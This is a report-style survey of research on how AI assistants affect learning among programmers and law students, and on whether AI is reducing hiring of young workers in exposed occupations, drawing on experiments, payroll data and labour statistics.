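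## Programmers who learn with an AI assistant

Unlike pilots, who must complete manual training, programmers need no licence, so researchers can randomly assign half of a group to learn with an AI assistant and the other half to learn without one. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers learning a tool that none of them had used before.

### Two tasks and a quiz

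The tool was Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as data from a server. Participants had at most 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. The assistant had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task if they asked.

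Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging (finding out why code fails). Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax mistakes are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query. According to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

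The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower than the group without AI, out of a possible 27. The two averages were about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI would beat roughly 77 percent of the AI group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1 in 100 such experiments (p = 0.010).

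The AI group probably scored about 15 percentage points lower than the group without AI, though the published figures don't quite agree. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, but Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17 percent. Anthropic gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, while its description of its chart puts the group without AI at about 65 percent, which fits the raw points better. In relative terms, a drop from 65 to 50 percent is almost a quarter.

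The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. The 35-minute limit probably cut those four people's times short, so the true time saving may be somewhat larger.

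How much time AI saves also depends on the task. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. Recordings showed people without AI getting stuck on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main experiment.

The gap between the groups was largest in debugging and smallest in code reading. The researchers hadn't planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. But if it holds up, AI did the most damage to debugging, the skill people need to work out why AI-written code fails.

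### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant without AI hit three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, only two had worked without AI.

Many of the errors were typing slips that taught programmers little about Trio, but fixing others required some understanding of the library. For example, calling an asynchronous function doesn't run it unless the programmer also writes "await", and Python shows a warning if the word is missing. Someone who gets this warning has to work out what "await" does, which the quiz tested. Bainbridge thought plant operators learned in much the same way.

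The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because Shen and Tamkin randomised access to AI, not the number of errors. The AI group also spent less time actively coding, and some may have read less carefully. One participant wrote, "I feel like I got lazy," and admitted skimming the introduction to Trio.

Typing out the assistant's code doesn't seem to help programmers learn. Some AI users pasted the code into their file and others copied it by hand, which took longer, but both groups had about the same quiz scores. If producing something yourself improves memory, as the generation effect suggests, the benefit in programming probably comes from working out the solution.

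### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
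| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked the AI only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them alone, yet they finished faster than everyone except those who delegated everything. The programmers who kept asking the AI to debug were the slowest and learned the least. This fits the idea that people learn from errors only when they resolve them themselves.

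But these patterns are correlations and don't show that one way of using AI causes more learning than another, because each participant chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming well would find it easier to ask a sharp conceptual question and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who was lost might paste in one error message after another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* makes the same point, and Anthropic also says its analysis draws no causal link. The groups are also tiny, and the highest average, 86 percent, comes from two people.

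Weighted by the number of people in each pattern, the 12 people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. This doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who use it well, because it compares the better-scoring half of one group with the whole of the other. The better-scoring half of the group without AI would also have beaten its own group's average.

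Other studies give better evidence that the way people use AI matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identified six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same AI tool more actively, for example by having an AI tutor withhold answers. Steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments but made no clear difference in the other two, so telling people to use AI thoughtfully may not be enough.

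### Experienced programmers, unfamiliar tool

According to the researchers' table, 29 of the 52 programmers had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's description of the participants as mostly junior. Most had also used asyncio, a better-known Python library for the same kind of programming.

The experiment therefore tested how working programmers learn a new tool, not how beginners enter the profession. It does show a narrow form of never-skilling, because nobody had used Trio before and so the AI group can't have forgotten it. But the participants already knew how to break a problem into parts, read an error message and recognise a suspicious design. A new recruit has to learn these skills over several years, and an hour with Trio can't show whether AI would interfere with that learning.

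People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but four people are too few to tell us much about beginners. AI might harm beginners more because they are less able to recognise what they haven't understood. But it might harm them less if they ask for explanations, since research on expertise reversal suggests that guidance helps beginners most.

The quiz also came right after the tasks, and participants earned a flat $150 regardless of how much they learned. A programmer who expected to maintain Trio code for the next year would have had more reason to study it, and could have learned later what they missed at first.

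### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, set a task closer to a code reviewer's job. Their 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code by hand, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors, such as a plus changed to a minus, in both finished pieces and in a ready-made version of the third. Participants had to find these errors, a task they hadn't been told about beforehand.

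In this crossover design, each person works under every condition, so differences in ability between people distort the comparison less. The researchers also varied the order and which task went with which condition.

| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated seconds per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 |

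All three differences in seconds per error were statistically significant, though the one between handwritten and AI-produced code only barely so (p = 0.043). Oertel and colleagues did not separately test the share of errors found, so the drop from 88.5 to 80 percent may partly be chance.

A second analysis left out the unseen code and adjusted for how well participants said they understood their solutions. In this analysis, the difference between handwritten and AI-produced code was no longer significant (p = 0.273). The first result may still hold, because writing code by hand may improve people's understanding of it, and adjusting for that understanding would then remove part of the effect. But the disadvantage of AI-produced code compared with handwritten code is much less certain than its advantage over unseen code.

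Participants took about 14 and a half minutes to produce this short piece of code with AI and almost 25 minutes without it. They spent only half a minute longer looking for errors in the AI-produced version, but they missed more of them, about one extra error for every three people. A missed error can later take up far more time than the ten minutes or so that AI saved.

Much of the advantage of handwritten code came from memory. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent for AI-produced code. The experiment therefore measured how well people knew a particular piece of code rather than how much better they had become at programming, since someone can know their own code very well without learning anything that helps with the next project.

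The interviews offer some support for Shen and Tamkin's explanation. Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One explained, "tests pass, zap, done." Five participants thought that making mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for errors later.

### Coding agents

A coding agent edits the user's files directly, so the user mostly writes instructions and approves changes. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation.

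In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied 54 computer science students, most of them postgraduates, who built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets and would not write the program. Ordinary chat assistants aren't this restricted, so the experiment comes closer to comparing an agent with programming by hand. It can't show whether agents are worse for learning than the kind of chat Shen and Tamkin tested.

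The agent users built a more accurate website than the chatbot users, and in less time. Both groups then answered questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. When asked which of two equivalent snippets came from their website, agent users chose correctly 59 percent of the time, not much better than guessing, compared with 96 percent for chatbot users. Agent users were also worse at explaining what a piece of their code was for, with 63 percent correct compared with 86 percent for chatbot users.

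People unsurprisingly don't recognise code they didn't write, and that may not matter much. Failing to understand its purpose is more worrying. But the two groups scored about the same, 74 and 75 percent, when asked to predict how changing a piece of the code would affect the website (p = 0.916), which is something a person maintaining a program needs to do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without knowing the code behind it.

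In the last part, everyone added features to their own website using only the restricted chatbot. The agent users did no worse (p = 0.712). According to Balepur and colleagues, the agent users had better code to build on but understood it less well, and these effects roughly cancelled out. An employer could reasonably accept weaker understanding in exchange for better code, at least as long as the agent keeps producing good code.

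The agent also made differences in ability harder to see in the finished websites. Among chatbot users, those who had scored higher on an initial web programming test built more accurate websites. Among agent users, prior skill made no clear difference to the website, but it still predicted how well they understood their code. A manager who saw only the websites would have had little idea which agent users could explain their work.

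Reviewing changes carefully may help programmers understand their code. Agent users who approved changes file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for those who let changes through by sending the next instruction. But the careful reviewers had also scored higher on the initial test, and even they understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

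### Studies that found no loss

Some experiments with programmers found that AI assistants had no clear effect on understanding. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar sports application, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. With Copilot, their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2. They answered 48 percent of the questions about the application correctly, compared with 52 percent without Copilot, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59).

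With only 15 people, this experiment could have missed a moderate loss or gain. Everyone also used Copilot second, after half an hour of working with the same application. That familiarity should have raised their scores and may have hidden a loss.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also found no major difference in comprehension among its 21 participants. But according to Oertel and colleagues' summary, participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it. Both null results come from small samples, so they don't outweigh Shen and Tamkin's finding, but they are a good reason to treat the exact size of that effect as uncertain.

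The strongest contrary result comes from outside programming. Contractor and Reyes had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

The two experiments gave participants different reasons to use AI. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Nearly all the students used most of the 35 minutes available, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Among the students who used AI, 61 percent used it only to support their own work, and 9 percent used it only to do the work for them. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish quickly and paid them the same however well they did. Half of the programmers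 whose AI use Shen and Tamkin classified relied on it heavily to write or debug code.

The subjects and the tests also differed, so the incentives may not explain the whole contrast. But a junior developer with a deadline is in much the same position as Shen and Tamkin's participants. If an employer rewards only finished code, the developer has little reason to use the time AI saves to understand that code.

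### The comparison with compilers

One objection is that programmers have been through a similar change before. Early programmers wrote machine code, the instructions a processor carries out directly. Compilers now generate it from more readable languages, and most programmers never learn to write or check it. Perhaps AI is the next step, and a future programmer who can't debug Python will be no worse off than one who can't debug machine code today.

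The usual reply is that compilers follow fixed rules, since they have to preserve the meaning that the programming language defines for each instruction. Compilers have bugs, but programmers meet them so rarely that hardly anyone checks the output. A request in English, however, can mean several things, and an AI model may answer the same request with different programs.

AI code can also be wrong. When Oertel and colleagues gave their model only the description of a simple grade calculator, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. It mixed up data types and carried out steps in the wrong order. But they used a fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and today's best models are far more capable. Unreliability therefore becomes a weaker reply to the compiler analogy as models improve.

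A more lasting difference is how much the programmer still has to decide. Someone using a compiler has to spell out the program's logic, including what should happen in unusual cases, and so practices this every day. Someone using an agent can leave those cases out, and the agent will choose for them. Even an agent that writes flawless code can't know what the user wanted but never mentioned. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, an agent added visual styling that the task didn't require. That was harmless, but an agent could just as easily make an unrequested choice about who may see a customer's records.

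People could catch some of these choices by testing what the program does, without reading its code. Agent users in the same experiment seemed to understand their website's behaviour about as well as the others did, which supports the analogy. But testing covers only the cases someone thinks to test, and programmers learn to think of such cases by writing the logic themselves.

The analogy with compilers is convincing for syntax, which Shen and Tamkin left out of their quiz, and for recognising one's own snippets, where Balepur and colleagues found their largest gap. It is much less convincing for debugging, as long as employers hold people responsible for faults the AI missed. Even compilers didn't make the ability to read machine code entirely obsolete, since the people who build and repair compilers still need it. If AI becomes as dependable as a compiler, the profession may need far fewer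 people who can debug code by hand, but it will still have to train them somewhere.

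## Hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Novices can learn on the job only if someone hires them. In the United States, fewer people in their early twenties now work in occupations where AI can do much of the work, while employment of older workers in those occupations has held up. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

### Young workers in American payroll records

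*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work current AI can do. They used ratings published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, in which the language model GPT-4 judged how susceptible individual work tasks were to automation. They combined the ratings for each occupation's tasks and sorted the occupations into five groups. Software developers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists rank high, while cleaners and manual labourers rank low. The ratings date from a much weaker generation of AI, but five other exposure measures gave similar results.

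The researchers then counted workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. The number of young workers fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. They had 89, which is 19 percent fewer. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, which suggests the cause was not a general slump in these occupations, since that should have affected them too.

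The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative fall of 13 percent, and a version that November reported 16 percent. Neither is directly comparable with the latest figure of 19 percent, because the measure changed. For the two earlier figures, the researchers compared employment in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm, separately for each age group. This removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as losing a big client. By the simpler measure used now, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened since, but by less than the rise from 13 to 19 percent suggests.

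The within-firm estimates still point to a fall in employment among the youngest workers and almost none among older ones. But their precision depends on which firms the researchers include, and better matching of jobs to occupations changed them more than it changed the simple counts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the 19 percent figure as a fact about employment, not an estimate of what AI caused.

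Firms shrank these jobs mostly by hiring less, which opened the gap between the most and least exposed occupations. Since 2022, young workers' chance of leaving or losing their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Young workers' employment growth also varied with how people used AI in their occupation. Using Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude, the researchers separated uses that replace a worker's effort from uses that support it. In occupations where replacement was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Supportive use had no such link to employment growth for young workers, and a small positive link for workers over 40. A general downturn wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

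### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

An occupation exposed to AI can include many employers that don't use it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tried to identify the employers that do. They used LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms, and almost 200 million job advertisements. The latest version of the paper, from May 2026, covers employment into 2025.

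They searched the advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work, and used a language model to check that each job fit that description. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such job. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters. These were less than 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared changes in employment at adopters and other firms. This comparison is valid only if employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without adoption, as junior employment did from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, and the relative decline reached about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to.

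The adopters might have run into trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm and tested whether the gap between them changed more at adopters. This removes the effect of any shock that hits everyone at a firm equally. They also allowed for industry trends that affect juniors and seniors differently. The fall was again about 9 percent. The design can't exclude a cause that mainly affects juniors at adopters, such as a company moving its junior work abroad in the same year that it starts investing in AI.

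Reduced hiring again accounts for most of the fall in the number of juniors. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere. Promotions also lower the junior count, but they rose too little to explain much of the fall.

The measure misses firms whose staff use AI without any formal project. These firms end up in the comparison group, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

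The result is puzzling at first, because experiments usually find that AI raises the productivity of inexperienced workers most. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain it with a model in which AI changes the demand for juniors in three ways:

- AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do.
- It makes juniors faster at their remaining tasks, so a firm may need fewer of them for the same output.
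- It lets juniors take on some tasks that seniors used to do, which creates more work for juniors.

The model holds wages and the firm's output fixed. If the firm also can't easily substitute one kind of task for another, the first two changes reduce junior jobs and only the third adds any. A firm that grew because of AI could still hire more juniors.

The researchers searched job advertisements for the first and third changes. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors, but senior tasks did not measurably replace them. This is hard to reconcile with PwC's expectation that new hires will quickly become reviewers, although firms may give juniors review work without advertising it.

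The timing is also odd, because junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when the models could do far less than they can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though they couldn't test this directly. If firms overestimated how soon AI could do these jobs, some of the fall could be temporary.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and remote work

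The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, using data from firms observed since 2018.

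| Adjusted for | Difference in growth since November 2022 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. But the gap kept widening after rates levelled off and began to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior jobs at firms that adopted AI responded differently to unexpected changes in rates.

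Another possible explanation is over-hiring, since many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. But the estimated fall hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded, and shrinks only slightly when technology firms are excluded. The same results make it less likely that the cause was a tax change that took effect in 2022 and stopped American firms from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. Both factors may still have affected programmers, but they can't explain the fall in other occupations.

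The over-hiring argument can be extended to all exposed occupations, which boomed relative to others early in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. Their relative employment was back to its earlier level around November 2022. If over-hiring were the only cause, the decline should have ended there, but it continued for about another 17 points. However, Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, so a longer trend may be contributing.

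Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of weak junior hiring. If juniors get less feedback from seniors who work from home, a firm may find them slower to train and less worth hiring. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work considerably weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data, even when they matched the method as closely as they could. They also found an employment gap in jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data and defined juniors differently, and it isn't clear which result is more reliable.

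Adjusting for education reduces the estimate most, by roughly half. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared, and graduates tend to work in exposed occupations. But AI is good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, so poorer education can't fully explain it. AI probably contributed, but its share of the 19 percent could be anywhere from well under half to nearly all.

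### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks whether the mix of occupations in the American economy is changing unusually. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in occupations it can automate should be falling. The lab's researchers reported in an article for Brookings that the mix was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In their update of 14 October 2026, they still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

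This is good evidence against mass displacement, and the payroll study's results are consistent with it. In the ADP sample, total employment grew about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample. Their shortfall in exposed occupations is roughly one job in a hundred, which could easily go unnoticed in a series covering workers of all ages.

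Humlum and Vestergaard linked large Danish surveys about AI use to records of workers and their employers. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, workers adopted AI quickly, but adoption had no detectable effect on earnings or hours. AI is therefore unlikely to have greatly reduced the work of people who already had jobs. But earnings and hours are much weaker evidence about people who weren't hired, and both American studies found the change in hiring.

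A Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of workers over 50 rose slightly. The age pattern matches the American one, but the fall is much smaller.

The ADP figure may also be too large for the United States as a whole, because the sample overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones between 2022 and 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The equivalent gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial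 services, their figures are similar, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. These sectors include many of the employers that train lawyers, accountants and programmers, so the ADP result is more credible for those employers than for the whole economy.

According to a review for Brookings, the overall evidence is inconclusive and it is premature to claim that particular groups have been harmed. This is a fair judgment about causes, but it is less persuasive about whether hiring has fallen, since two American studies with different data and methods both found that it had.

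### Evidence from the second half of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at the summer of 2026, when the newest graduates were searching for work. They used a monthly government survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates normally rises by nearly two percentage points in summer, so they compared June through August with the same months in earlier years.

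Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment in 2026 and no significant rise relative to either comparison group. Official statistics don't count graduates as unemployed if they want a job but haven't searched recently. Including them added almost two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

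Unemployment could stay flat even while fewer novices enter a profession, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss in exposed ones, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only 1.9 percent lower. Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

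Individual searches can still be very hard. Irene Chang, who graduated in industrial engineering in May 2026, told NPR that she had sent about 450 applications and got about 19 interviews and no offers (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). AI may not be the reason, since hiring has slowed across the economy, and a general slowdown is hardest on people who don't yet have a job.

Headcounts at technology firms are a poor guide to junior hiring. India's top IT firms added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a sharp contraction in entry-level demand. That is plausible because these firms have traditionally recruited many graduates, but they could also have hired thousands of junior workers to replace people who left. Amazon announced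 more than 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and early 2026, but the total doesn't show how many of those jobs were junior, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company blamed bureaucracy, not AI.

Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) describes an October report in which most firms planned to continue entry-level hiring. A firm could do so and still cut its intake sharply, for example from fifty to ten. In December, EconoTimes' *Companies Investing in AI Favor Experienced Workers as Newcomer Opportunities Narrow* (2026) reported that American employers had advertised more jobs for experienced workers over the past year, while opportunities for newcomers declined.

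Students seem to be responding. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data released in October. Graduate enrolment has fallen too. Press coverage links the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but enrolment figures don't record why students chose another subject.

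The drop in undergraduate enrolment can't explain much of the fall in young workers' employment up to June 2026, because most of the missing students would not have graduated yet. It will affect later figures, and economists will then have more trouble telling whether employment fell because AI reduced the demand for novices or because fewer students enrolled. If employers want more junior programmers in 2030, they may find too few graduates.

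### Fewer novices and different work

A fall in junior jobs reduces the number of people who can become experts, but it does not necessarily affect how well each of them learns. If an accounting firm hires 80 trainees instead of 100 and gives each the same work as before, it will eventually have fewer experienced accountants, but each will be about as capable. The remaining trainees might even learn more, as surgical residents could if fewer of them shared the same amount of console time.

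Conversely, a change in tasks can deprive trainees of practice without reducing headcount. The firm might still hire 100 trainees but have AI do the vouching. Soundararajan, in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, worries that senior staff may stop delegating when AI does the work better than a junior can. Payroll records would not show that change, so we can't tell from employment figures whether never-skilling is happening.

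Hosseini and Lichtinger's results suggest that the same firms may be both hiring fewer juniors and dropping AI-exposed tasks from the junior jobs they still advertise. These changes need different remedies, because hiring more trainees would not help much if they only approved what the AI produced, and better training would not help graduates who were never hired.

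## Junior lawyers and routine legal work

Large law firms still hire thousands of graduates a year, but AI can now do much of the work those graduates used to start with. New salaried lawyers, called first-year associates, have traditionally spent much of their time on document review, contract checking, legal research and first drafts. Clients usually paid for this work by the hour, so we can put a price on a novice's practice. Researchers have also tested law students after taking the AI away, and the result was more encouraging than the one Shen and Tamkin got when they did the same with programmers.

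### What the routine work involved

In a lawsuit, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, so associates read thousands of emails to find them. They hold back any that are privileged, such as a client's request for legal advice. When one company buys another, associates check the target's contracts for terms that could cause trouble, such as a clause that lets a major customer leave after a sale. They also look up how courts have decided similar questions and write drafts for a senior lawyer to correct.

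Lawyers expect document review to teach a sense of which facts matter in a case. Someone who has checked many contracts should know what an ordinary one looks like and notice when a clause is odd or missing. Research should teach the difference between settled and uncertain law, and drafting should teach precision. In *The training crisis*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins write that lawyers gain judgment by drafting hundreds of clauses and having a senior partner tear their work apart and explain why.

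Firms have rarely organised any of this as a course. The same centre's *Advocating for Apprenticeship* describes new lawyers' on-the-job training as almost always informal and hardly ever tied to licensing. After associates pass the bar exam, nobody regularly tests these skills the way airlines test their pilots.

### The price of 100 hours

A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. At $500 an hour, 100 hours of review brings in $50,000. Suppose AI reads the contracts first and the associate needs only 10 hours to check the results. The bill would fall to $5,000, so the firm would lose $45,000 in revenue and the associate would lose 90 hours of practice.

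If the firm charged a fixed price of $50,000 for the review, it would lose no revenue, but the associate would still work only 10 hours and get less practice. If it took on ten such reviews instead of one, the associate would work 100 hours and see ten times as many deals, but would mostly be checking what the AI had found.

How much the associate learns in the remaining 10 hours depends on how they are spent. The associate could learn a good deal by working out why the AI flagged 30 unusual clauses, but would learn much less by just approving a summary and would then never see the clauses the AI missed.

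It isn't clear that law firms are losing hours overall. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) describes two October reports by legal software companies. Clio reported that AI is raising billable hours, while Everlaw reported that companies' in-house lawyers are using AI to cut their spending on outside firms. Both could be right, since a firm can bill more hours in total while losing routine ones.

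### Legal work with AI

Most experiments in law have measured how well people perform while using AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, in which law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI made them much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students AI help with legal complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. When the AI highlighted important passages, the students took 30 percent less time, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries neither saved time nor improved the work. Highlighting also keeps novices reading the original document, though the experiment didn't measure learning.

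Later models improved quality too. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, published a trial they had first released in 2025, with 127 students from two American law schools. The students did six tasks typical of a junior associate's work, such as writing a memo, analysing a complaint and drafting a contract. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent, a research tool that bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. LawNext (2025) gives these results:

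| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, four of six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, five of six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations (invented facts or sources), total | 11 | 3 |

Students using Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Quality improved mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract the students drafted.

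The largest time saving in this trial was 37 percent. At that rate, the contract review in the billing example would take 63 hours and the firm would lose $18,500, compared with $45,000 at a 90 percent saving. But the students used AI from 2024 for short writing and analysis tasks, not bulk review. A 90 percent saving may be realistic for current systems reading hundreds of similar contracts, though this trial can't confirm it.

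AI assistance can also improve accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI tool made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt cases where the defendant had not responded. None of these results shows what users could do later without the tool.

### Law students after the AI was gone

Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, tested this with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota. The subject was unfamiliar: restrictions on an object that bind its later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the four tasks:

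1. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo summarising the law. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half had no AI.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the law to a client's situation, again without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

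The researchers predicted that students who used AI at the start would do worse once they lost it. Those students wrote first memos that were 50 to 70 percent better than the other group's, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They showed no loss of comprehension on the multiple-choice questions, and their second memos were also better.

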